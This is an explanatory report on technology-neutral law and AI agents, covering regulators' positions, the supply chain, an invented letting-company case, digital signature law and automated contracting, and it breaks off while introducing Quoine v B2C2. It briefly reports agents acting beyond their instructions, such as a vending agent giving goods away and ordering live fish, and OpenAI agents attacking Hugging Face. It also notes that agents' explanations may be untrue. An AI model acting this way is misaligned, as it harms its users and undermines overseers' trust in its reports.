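# Technology-neutral law and autonomous AI agents

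## What a technology-neutral law is, and what an AI agent is

A technology-neutral law regulates conduct or its effects, whatever technology a person uses. Homicide law is an example. AEI, an American think tank that favours technology-neutral laws, notes that the law barred killing people long before AI, "whether with a hammer, an automobile, an automated threshing machine" or anything else. A technology-specific law applies only where a named or described technology is present. A capability-specific rule applies when a system can do a particular thing, or has permission to do it, such as spending money or acting without approval.

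AI agents have made it urgent to choose between these kinds of rule. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps itself and acts on outside systems with little human involvement. Much existing law depends on what a person did, knew or should have foreseen, but a person who uses an agent may have chosen only the goal. Scholars disagree about how the law should respond. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the general tools of the common law, while Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that agents require a fundamental shift in oversight.

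Regulators have had to take a position in the meantime. Four British authorities, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), outlines how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November, and a week later the financial regulator, the FCA, published its own expectations of firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, had been blunter. Its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

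In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on consumer agents on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported the same day that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The European Union has a dedicated statute, the AI Act, but lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Until then, Europe too must rely more on older, more general law.

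### AI agents

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and concluded that no major treaty, statute or regulation contains a widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The working descriptions overlap a good deal, though. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, start from the large language model, the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots, and name three features that an agent adds to it:

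- The user sets the goal, but the AI determines the means and can change them as new information comes in.
- The AI can use information tools and recruit other AIs as assistants.
- The AI acts directly on external systems, for instance by starting transactions or making payments.

Reed and colleagues call the freedom in the first feature solution autonomy and distinguish it from goal autonomy, which they say only the human user has. An experiment that Anthropic reported in June 2025, retold by Gardhouse and colleagues, shows the difference. Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the specialty drinks that people asked for, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and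 ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. People gave the agent the goal of making a profit, but it bought the fish without being instructed to.

The line between goals and means is not always clear. A broad goal such as "make a profit" leaves the agent to set smaller goals along the way, and the broader the instruction, the less a person has decided. Even then, someone outside the system chose the original goal.

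Earlier software could also act without approval, such as a program that renews subscriptions at midnight, but it followed a path that a programmer wrote in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in an agent, a probabilistic model trained on data generates the plan as it goes, which makes the behaviour harder to predict. Reed and colleagues think that agents are only partly comparable to employees, whose behaviour is also hard to predict and for whom employers have always answered. An agent may mistake correlation for causation, its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect, and the explanation it produces for a decision may not be the true one.

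The word "agent" can be confusing because it has a different meaning in law, where an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and whose acts can bind that principal. The technical term does not imply this relationship, and an AI agent need not be a person in any legal sense.

Writers disagree about how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out a scale, from tools that only propose actions for a human to approve, through systems that handle well-defined subtasks or hand control back when they meet something unexpected, to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. Osmond and Jego reject the idea of a scale and distinguish agents from chatbots by their architecture. A chatbot runs the model once and returns text, whereas an agent has access to tools and runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing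 the result. On this view, a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in such a loop with permission to alter a database has a lot.

Both descriptions can be true at once, because a system either has the loop and the tools or lacks them, but it can take more or fewer of its steps without approval. The choice between them matters to whoever drafts a law. Osmond and Jego warn that a definition reserved for the top levels of a scale would create a safe harbour for single-model agents lower down that already plan and act in many steps. They object similarly to definitions that require several agents working together. An OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" generally for several coordinated agents that pursue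 complex aims over longer periods, but a single agent with a payment card is enough to raise most of the legal questions.

### Developer, deployer and user

Several companies are usually involved in providing an agent. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer adapts it into a service for a particular purpose, and there may be several deployers, working in sequence or in parallel. The user then uses the service. The last party Reed and colleagues identify is the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but has no part in producing it.

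Each party in this chain knows different things. The developer knows the model's limitations and the failure modes found so far, but not how people will use it. The deployer customises the model for the setting where harm may occur, and is often a smaller company with less technical skill. The user understands its own business best but may never hear of the faults that the developer found. A risk can also arise from combining two companies' components, and may stay hidden until the user switches the service on.

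Other sources use some of these terms differently. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a model or a system, so the word can cover both the developer and the deployer described above. It uses "deployer" for the company that puts the system to use, which this report calls the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a computer science paper, defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request, so one agent can be the user of another. Legal duties must fall on a person or a company, so for legal purposes the user is the person or company at the start of such a series of requests.

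### One rule in three forms

Suppose a legislature wants to protect customers from charges they never agreed to. It could write a technology-neutral rule: "A business that charges a customer for something the customer did not agree to buy must refund the money." It could name a technology: "A business that uses a large language model in taking orders must refund any charge for something the customer did not agree to buy." Or it could name a capability: "A business that uses a system with permission to place orders without a person's approval of each one must refund any charge for something the customer did not agree to buy." The duty is the same in all three versions, but the condition that triggers it differs, so each version covers a different set of cases.

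| What led to the unwanted charge | Neutral | Technology-specific | Capability-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk typed in the wrong order | Yes | No | No |
| A fixed script with no AI renewed a cancelled subscription by itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| A language model drafted the order and a clerk confirmed it without reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent based on a language model placed the order by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
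| An agent based on some later kind of model placed the order by itself | Yes | No | Yes |

As the third row shows, a business can get around the capability-specific version by hiring someone to click "confirm". Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to check an AI's suggestions will come to rubber-stamp them.

Whether any of the three forms is too wide or too narrow depends on the rule's purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. If the purpose is that nobody should pay for what they did not order, the neutral version fits and the other two are under-inclusive. Suppose instead that the legislature fears a machine that repeats one error ten thousand times overnight, and wants businesses to set an automatic spending cap. A neutral rule would needlessly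 impose the cap on the clerk as well. The version that names language models would do worse, because it would cover the order that a clerk confirmed and miss the runaway script. The International Center for Law & Economics, which holds that neutral statutes already deal with most harms from AI, warns of this kind of double failure in technology-specific rules as "targeting errors".

Few statutes are purely technology-neutral. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, define technology as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability. Almost every statute mentions some technology under a definition this wide, so it helps to ask which technologies a given law is neutral between. The AI Act singles out AI but is neutral between kinds of AI. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from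 its input how to generate outputs. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this definition functional and technology-neutral. The Act does not define "agent", which they regard as a deliberate choice that spares the legislature from rewriting the definition whenever AI architectures change.

Senator Warner's bill comes closer to the capability-specific form. It concerns a "custodial user agent", which the discussion draft defines as software "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider" on the user's behalf, within limits that the user can revoke (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). Whether software meets this definition depends on the user's permission, regardless of how the software works internally.

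Naming the technology directly has proved awkward. When a committee of the California State Assembly examined a bill that would have state bodies take account of "agentic AI", the committee amended the bill to replace its definition of the term with another from the bill's author. An advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had said it would support the bill only if the definition was changed.

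### The parts of a rule

A law can be technology-neutral in one part and specific to a technology in another. For example, a law California enacted in 2025 bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. Courts therefore still decide these cases under general rules about harm, except that the AI provision rules out one argument.

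Five parts of a rule deserve separate attention where agents are concerned. The refund rule can illustrate all of them.

- Whom the rule binds. The refund rule binds "a business", and behind an agent there may be three. The rule also depends on attribution, the legal step that treats what a machine did as the act of a person or company.
- What conduct it covers. Here the conduct is charging a customer without agreement. Other rules use verbs such as "sign", "enter" or "decide", which lawmakers chose with people in mind.
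- What state of mind it requires. Lawyers call this the mental element: the intention, knowledge or recklessness that someone must prove. The refund rule has none. Add the word "knowingly", and a customer would have to show that somebody at the business knew about the charge, though perhaps nobody did.
- What standard it sets. As drafted, the refund rule imposes strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. A gentler version would excuse a business that had taken reasonable care. Somebody would then have to say what reasonable care means for a system whose steps nobody can list in advance.
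- What remedy it gives. The refund rule gives money back. Other remedies include damages, fines and court orders to stop, and an order to stop is worth little if the company cannot halt its agent. *The Law of Stop* locates the hardest cases where a human is at most an occasional overseer.

One of these parts can fail without affecting the others. If the word "knowingly" lets every business that uses an agent escape liability, the legislature can delete or replace that word without changing the rest of the statute.

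### The letting company

An invented case can show how each body of law applies. A letting company has 40 empty flats. It subscribes to a property-management agent that a software firm, the deployer, has built on a large AI developer's model. The company's manager gives the agent the goal of filling all 40 flats by the end of the month. The manager also gives it access to the company's email account, a payment card with a spending limit and permission to sign tenancy contracts in the company's name. Nobody at the company approves the individual steps.

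The agent advertises the flats and answers enquiries. It buys credit reports on applicants, scores the applicants and rejects many of them by email. It logs in to other firms' websites to post listings and look up competing rents, though one site's terms of use forbid automated visitors. By the third week it has signed 40 contracts, including one at a rent the manager would have refused. The manager first reads the agent's log after the last flat has been let.

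Each of these steps resembles work that companies already give to agents. Nannini and colleagues list deployed agents that screen job applications, rank candidates and draft rejection emails, and others that check invoices and trigger payments.

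## The arguments for and against technology neutrality

Most of the law that applies to the letting company is older than AI agents, and much of it mentions no technology. Supporters of technology neutrality see this as a strength, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, counted more than four hundred articles that referred to technology-neutral laws. Few of them considered what the term means or how a legislature might achieve neutrality.

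### What the phrase can mean

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined neutrality as one of the slogans of internet policy. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that its supporters use the word in several divergent senses. (This is Chris Reed, who also led the 2026 study of agents described above.) At least four meanings are in use:

- The same rules online and offline. A tenancy contract that the agent signs by email should have the same force as one on paper.
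- No favoured technology. A statute should not require one kind of signature software if another does the job equally well.
- Equal effects. Whatever its wording, a rule should not weigh more heavily on one technology than on another that raises the same concern.
- Wording that lasts. The rule should still work after people have replaced today's tools.

These aims can conflict. Bennett Moses gives the example of junk faxes, which a legislature might reasonably restrict more tightly than junk email because the costs differ. Such a statute would be fair in its effects, but it would have to name the fax machine and so would become outdated.

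Koops treats neutrality mainly as advice to legislators, and as a matter of degree. Legislation should be abstract enough to last as technology changes, but specific enough that people can tell what it requires. How abstract it should be depends on the purpose of the rule, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty.

### Arguments for neutrality

The most familiar argument for technology neutrality is that neutral laws last longer. Technology changes faster than legislatures amend statutes, so a rule that names a tool stops working when people stop using that tool. *Is There a There There*, a 2001 paper on jurisdiction over internet disputes, used this reasoning against legal tests based on the internet of the time. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example. Congress meant it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital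 tapes. People later copied music over the internet, and as Bennett Moses explains, the Act brought the owners no compensation for it.

Bennett Moses nevertheless doubts that better drafting can solve the problem, and uses car brakes as an example. A rule that all vehicles must have ABS brakes favours one technology. The legislature could instead require every vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, which is fair to all existing brakes. But if someone invented a car that braked poorly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, this rule would ban it for no good reason. A more general rule against harmful collisions with stationary objects would allow the bouncing car, but would not deal properly with flying cars. Only a rule as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" would cover every future invention, and it would give car makers almost no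 guidance.

She advises drafting at the highest level of generality at which the rule still works in practice. That level varies a good deal between rules. Limits on market power work well in very general terms. So does the refund rule in the previous section, since a business can tell what it must do without knowing how the order came about. The automatic spending cap discussed there is harder to generalise because it makes sense only for machines.

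A second argument for technology neutrality is that legislators know too little about a new technology to regulate it well early on. *Law Proofing the Future* starts from Friedrich Hayek's point that good decisions often need local and changing knowledge that no central body can collect. Lawmakers who regulate early must therefore guess how the technology will develop, often under pressure from public alarm, and a wrong guess can lock in early designs. Judges, by contrast, decide particular disputes after the event, using existing general principles of contract, negligence and fraud. The article concludes that legal changes in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

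However, lawmakers who write neutral rules have to guess about the future too. In Bennett Moses's example, a lawmaker in 1800 would have seen no ambiguity in the word "mother" and could hardly have foreseen that one woman might carry another's genetic child. Waiting for disputes to reach a court also has drawbacks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) favours neutral rules in general but makes an exception for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where a remedy after the event may be inadequate. It draws a comparison with nuclear safety, where governments restrict access to materials and prescribe how facilities operate. The case for waiting is much stronger when money can repair the harm, as with an unwanted lease or an overspent payment card.

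The third argument is that technology-specific statutes tend to suit large companies, which lobby harder because they have much more at stake than any individual member of the public. As an example of harm to small competitors, *Law Proofing the Future* cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said that it did not have the means to comply. The article adds that specific rules are difficult to update. Changing a regulation requires so many procedures that American agencies often issue informal guidance instead, a problem that lawyers call ossification.

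This example shows that compliance can be expensive, but complying with a neutral rule can be expensive too. The article cites research on how the data-sharing restrictions in the GDPR, the EU's largely neutral data protection law, affected innovation in apps. Companies can also lobby over neutral statutes. The argument is therefore mostly for fewer detailed rules of any kind, and the article defends judge-made common law rather than neutral regulation by an agency.

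A more direct reason for neutrality is that people can evade technology-specific rules by switching technologies. European rules on genetically modified crops, as Wang and colleagues describe them, target crops altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This method still let them produce commercially useful traits, with risks that may be as great or greater. A rule about the crop's traits or risks would have removed the reason to switch.

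Even here, neutrality only partly addresses the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gaps of this kind strictly come from precise rules rather than open standards. A neutral rule can be precise, such as a stopping distance in metres, and a technology-specific rule can be open, such as a requirement that image generators have filters that make their output fair. Wang and colleagues still expect technology-specific laws to be precise more often, because lawmakers who name a technology usually want a rule that is easy to administer and tend to express it in numbers.

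Finally, AI is hard to define. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) calls artificial intelligence a marketing term and challenges readers to explain why Colorado's statutory definition would not cover an ordinary light switch. The example is a stretch, since the definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, but the worry about breadth is reasonable. That worry applies less to capability-specific rules, which need not define AI.

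### Arguments against neutrality

Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that a law that names no technology can still be based on assumptions about one, and that these become visible when a new technology doesn't fit them. He proposes to "reverse engineer" laws by reading them for the technology their drafters had in mind. His main example is the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which he found more neutral than its age might suggest but not free of hidden assumptions. He concludes that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth, and offers legislators a choice along three scales instead: whether a law addresses means or ends, whether it promotes or restricts, and how abstract it is.

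Online content law shows how this can happen with agents. The EU's Digital Services Act is not limited to any particular kind of software, but Reed and colleagues point out that it covers information that one user provides and another requests. That describes a site that hosts users' posts. Many platforms now let users prompt a built-in AI to create content, and some scholars argue that the result falls outside the Act because the user and the platform made it together.

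The British Online Safety Act is wider but covers content that a "user" of the service generates, uploads or shares. If a company tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent decides what to post and prompts the platform's own AI to make it, it is unclear whether a user has generated anything. The regulator, Ofcom, faced a related limit when it investigated X. It could examine whether the platform had properly dealt with the risk that users would encounter illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

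Laws that name a technology have the same problem, because they depend even more heavily on their drafters' assumptions about it. Their advantage is that everyone can see those assumptions. Courts can also correct an outdated assumption, at least in rules they made themselves. An old American rule of evidence admitted a business record only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so printouts failed the test, and Bennett Moses reports that many courts changed the rule to admit them. Courts have less freedom when a statute fixes the limits of a regulator's powers, as in Ofcom's case.

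The short life of specific laws can also be an advantage. The best-known statement of this view is Paul Ohm's article *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), cited in Ojanen's study of the EU AI Act, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025). Ohm argues that specific laws make legislatures reconsider. If a surveillance law covers only telephones, lawmakers have to debate the matter again when people move to something else, whereas a neutral law extends to the new technology without that debate.

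The legal scholar Orin Kerr draws the opposite conclusion about a related area of law. American courts have generally held that the constitutional protection against searches does not cover information that a person has given to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. According to the Cato Institute's critique of his view, *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, Kerr values this doctrine partly because it is neutral, in that it prevents criminals from using a new technology to upset the existing balance between security and privacy.

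Kerr's argument works if the old balance is still right. A phone company once held little more than the numbers a customer had dialled, whereas the provider of a personal AI agent may hold the customer's email, purchases and plans. Applying the same doctrine to both would give the police far more information than before. Ohm has good reason to want a new decision in a case like this.

The weakness in Ohm's argument is that the legislature may never reconsider a law that has lapsed. Until it does, citizens are freer if the law gave the police a power, but people are exposed if the law protected them. Most of the rules that matter for tenants and consumers dealing with agents are protections. Koops suggests a mixture of abstract and concrete rules that lawmakers evaluate periodically. Scheduled reviews would prompt reconsideration without first leaving a gap in the law.

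Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) argue in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* that lawmakers with a neutral aim sometimes need a specific rule to achieve it. They separate three objectives that writers on neutrality often conflate. The innovation objective is to avoid rules that privilege one design and so stifle others. The sustainability objective is to write laws abstractly enough that they do not soon become outdated. The compensation objective is to restore protection when a particular design threatens the substance of a human right. They use the example of the EU's 2009 directive on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device and can use to track them. The directive included a rule about storing information on people's devices because the means of tracking had changed, although the right to privacy had not.

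Agents could call for the same kind of compensation. Suppose a rejected tenant has a right to be told why. A clerk who made the decision can usually answer, but an agent's explanation may not be the true one. To protect the tenant equally well, a legislature might have to require a reliable record of the agent's inputs and actions, which it would not need to require of the clerk.

Supporters of almost any technology-specific rule can describe it as compensation, so it is hard to decide where to stop. Wang and colleagues suggest three conditions for using such a rule: neutral regulation must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One of their candidates is a rule requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people made without consent. Laws against making or sharing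 such images already exist, but people can use the generators to cause harm immediately, cheaply and on a large scale, and the images are hard to remove. Wang and colleagues admit that people have so far been able to evade the filters. The record-keeping rule for letting agents would probably meet the first condition, but whether the risk is severe enough would depend on how many tenants agents reject and on what grounds.

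### Certainty and the power to interpret

Bennett Moses concludes from her braking example that neutrality should be a property of the legal system as a whole, because no single statute can achieve it. The legislature can set a fairly general goal and leave an agency to write and revise the operational rules. Judges can interpret rules according to their purpose. Law reform bodies can look for problems that neither an agency nor a court has dealt with, by listing what a new technology makes possible and checking whether each existing rule still serves its purpose when applied to it. She points out that there were no traffic laws before the wheel was invented, so some new activities will need new law however well lawmakers drafted the existing rules.

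Bennett Moses's confidence in agencies and the complaint about ossification could both be justified, because they rest on different comparisons. She compares agencies with legislatures and finds that agencies, especially those with technical experts, can act faster. *Law Proofing the Future* compares agencies' detailed rules with general common law, which needs less revision. Part of her argument is out of date, though. She relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency could resolve doubts about its meaning quickly. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and judges now resolve those doubts.

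One drawback of general wording is legal uncertainty. A business that must take "appropriate" measures may not learn what they are until a regulator or court tells it. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues found that the regulators they studied were still at the stage of research papers or consultations on autonomous AI. Firms were reluctant to build safeguards that might not satisfy the regulator. The FCA has since published its expectations for agents, which helps the firms it supervises, but it does not usually supervise letting companies. Koops would reduce the uncertainty by putting abstract rules in the statute and concrete ones at a lower level, where they are easier to replace.

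The other drawback is that someone other than the policymaker decides what the law means for a given technology. Almada's *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* argues that the various meanings of neutrality all involve delegation, because policymakers always leave another body to determine whether and how technical details matter. The important questions are then who receives this power and what safeguards apply. The Amsterdam Law and Technology Institute's notice of a talk by Almada, *Marco Almada on technology neutrality* (2026), summarises his conclusion that in EU digital regulation this delegation concentrates power in certain public and private actors and weakens accountability. The doctoral thesis *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* looks for gaps in competence and legitimacy, since the body that fills in the details may lack expertise, democratic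 authority or both.

Specific rules reduce this power without removing it. Somebody still has to decide whether a product fits the definition, but that is a narrower question, and the legislature has settled more of the policy in public. This is a better reason for specific rules than the hope that a precise definition will last.

### Knowledge and control

The arguments so far would apply to almost any new technology, but Reed and colleagues raise one that is specific to autonomous systems. Regulators hold a firm responsible on the assumption that its staff can predict the risks of its activities, put controls in place and explain any failure. This is fair only if the same party has both knowledge of the risks and control over them. An agent that chooses its own steps weakens both. Since some of the knowledge stays with the developer and the deployer, the user may have to answer for risks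 that it can neither see nor prevent.

How much this matters depends on the kind of duty. An outcome duty requires a result, and in theory the reason for failure is irrelevant. For example, the letting company must not charge an unlawful fee, whatever its manager knew about the agent. A process duty requires steps such as assessing risks, installing safeguards, monitoring the system and correcting faults. The manager cannot assess a model without information about it, and cannot be sure of correcting a fault without knowing its cause.

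Outcome duties therefore work better for agents, but Reed and colleagues show that they are less strict than they look. Data protection and British financial regulation both require outcomes, yet regulators issue guidance and tend to be lenient towards firms that follow it. They also expect firms to manage risk through internal governance. Governance can reduce failures but not eliminate them, so a heavy penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. What the firm could have known therefore still matters when regulators enforce the duty.

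A regulator can easily check that a firm has met a process duty, such as carrying out a test or completing a document, but these steps improve safety only if the lawmaker correctly predicted which ones would matter. Monitoring an agent closely can also put a firm at a disadvantage, because it produces evidence of the firm's own breaches, whereas a firm that barely monitors can plausibly say that it did not know.

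This defect does not follow from technology neutrality, because a statute that named AI agents and put every duty on the user would share it. Neutral rules can also cover suppliers, as two sets of rules in British financial regulation already do. The FCA's outsourcing rules require a firm to ensure that its service provider discloses developments that could materially affect its performance, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data. A separate regime lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system. Both can apply to an AI developer, although neither is limited to AI services.

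Such rules have practical limits. AI suppliers are likely to resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict, and many are abroad, where their governments may object to foreign regulation. A small letting company also has much less bargaining power than a bank. These are reasons to put some duties directly on suppliers, which a neutral law can also do. Reed and colleagues themselves conclude that required outcomes, guidance and risk governance are "still appropriate tools", provided regulation extends to the supply chain.

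Railway law went through a similar change in the nineteenth century. American courts limited employers' liability for injured workers partly because they considered the workers best placed to keep the railway safe. Power brakes and automatic couplers came later, and only the companies could install them. Bennett Moses reports that of 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made certain safety devices compulsory and barred companies that did not use them from arguing that an injured worker had assumed the risk. The general doctrine had left responsibility with the workers after they no longer had the most control. Congress corrected this by shifting responsibility to the companies, but it also specified the equipment they had to use.

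Agents may likewise need some specific rules even after the law applies to their suppliers. Sharing information does not help with a risk that nobody yet knows about, but strict liability for the outcome can still compensate the victim, and it can be entirely neutral. The standard of care is harder to keep neutral, because judges normally ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they cannot put themselves in the place of an AI. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring the system to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, which keeps the existing standard and lets human experts give evidence about it.

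Neutral rules work least well for supervision. A business might meet a duty to supervise whoever acts for it by looking through a clerk's files once a week, but an agent could sign every lease before the first review. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that firms need technical limits on what it can do and logs that people can read while it is running. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour. Requiring such controls for a clerk, or for software that only drafts letters, would make little sense. A rule triggered by permission to act without approval would apply to the letting company's agent, and could require it to ask the manager before accepting a rent below a set minimum.

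## Electronic signatures and contracts made by software

Many statutes required a signed document, and in the 1990s businesses wanted to know whether an electronic message could count as one. Lawmakers tried both technology-specific and technology-neutral wording. Utah wrote a single cryptographic system into law, while the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, accepted any electronic method that served the same functions as paper.

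### Utah's system and the UN's test

The Utah Digital Signature Act became law on 9 March 1995. It relied on public-key cryptography, which *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) explains. Each signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a linked public key. To sign a document, the signer's software computes a short digest of the text and encrypts it with the private key. The recipient decrypts the digest with the public key and compares it with a new digest computed from the document. If the two match, the holder of the private key signed that exact text. To establish who holds the key, a company called a certification authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate. Under the Act, a state agency oversaw these companies and vouched for them.

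The Act attracted considerable interest. Biddle reported that more than ten other states were developing similar legislation. According to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*, other governments and Fortune 500 companies asked Utah officials about the Act. Government Technology quoted a forecast that national banks would supply keys for large transactions and the local body shop would supply them for small ones.

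Utah's legislature stopped requiring the state agency to act as a certification authority in *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000), which changed "shall" to "may". In the same year it enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a technology-neutral statute that most American states share, so Utah had both technology-specific and neutral laws. A blog post of December 2005, *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, remarked that the Digital Signature Act was "not being used". The governor signed its repeal on 10 March 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* says Utah repealed the Act because its commitment to one technology was inconsistent with newer, neutral state and federal laws, and because the technology had not been widely adopted in the state.

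Naming a technology was only part of the problem with Utah's Act. Biddle's main complaint was that the Act exposed people who used digital signatures to potentially unlimited losses while in effect capping what a certification authority would have to pay, a mistake that a technology-neutral statute could also have made. The original Act endorsed a certificate format called X.509, as FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* notes, and web browsers now use certificates in that format to check the identity of websites. Utah's error in choosing the technology was to expect that people would also want to use it to sign everyday documents.

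A paper signature identifies the signer and shows that the signer approves the text. Under Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), any method that does both is acceptable, provided it is as reliable as the purpose and circumstances require. This approach is called functional equivalence. A typed name might be enough for an order of printer paper, while a bank would want more before making a large transfer. By July 2024, more than 90 states had enacted the Model Law, according to UNCITRAL (2025). Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* counts over 100 jurisdictions, including all those in Canada. Because this standard is flexible, a signer may not learn whether a method was reliable enough until somebody disputes it.

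The European Union's 1999 directive on electronic signatures fell between a technology-neutral law and one like Utah's. Under its neutral rule, courts could not reject a signature merely because it was electronic. But it guaranteed equality with a handwritten signature only to a more secure kind, which needed a secure device and a certificate from a qualified provider. The directive mentioned public and private cryptographic keys only as examples, but its requirements described a system very like Utah's. In 2006 the European Commission reported that take-up was slow. The eIDAS Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2016, kept both levels of signature.

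A technology-neutral signature law can still rest on assumptions about how people prove who they are. Whitley argues in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* that technology-neutral policies fail to deal with discontinuous changes such as zero-knowledge systems, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. AI agents upset a different assumption, that the signer has read and approved the text. When the letting company's agent signs a tenancy contract, the signature can be traced to the company's account, but no one at the company has read and approved the contract.

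### Contracts that no human reviewed

Legislatures dealt with part of this problem long before language models existed. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as any program or automated means that acts without an individual's review. The official comment states that the Act was written for programs that stay within their preset instructions, but that some might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", in which case courts could interpret the definition accordingly. Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in contracts contains a similar rule that also covers contracts between a program and a person.

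Both provisions remove only the objection that no person reviewed the transaction. They do not settle whose contract it is or what happens when the program does something absurd. UNCITRAL took up these questions in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. It did not use functional equivalence this time, because automated contracting does not always have a clear equivalent on paper.

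The new Model Law applies to any computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL calls this definition technology-neutral, and it does avoid the term "artificial intelligence". The definition is also capability-specific in the sense used here, because coverage depends on what a system can do unsupervised. The law expressly covers systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

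Article 7 allows the parties to agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out, meaning whoever has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A surprising outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. Under Article 10, a party cannot escape a legal duty just because it used an automated system.

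Article 8 then softens the result for unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

This article is optional because some delegates thought existing contract law was adequate and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. UNCITRAL's guide describes the article as "medium-specific", since it gives the user of software a way out that the same text would not give a person dealing on paper. Contracts can also exclude it. For example, a large supplier could state that all orders are final. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides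 terms that businesses could put in their own contracts.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a bargain between two programs stands when no human would have made it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The program stopped placing new offers, and over six days the old ones ran out.

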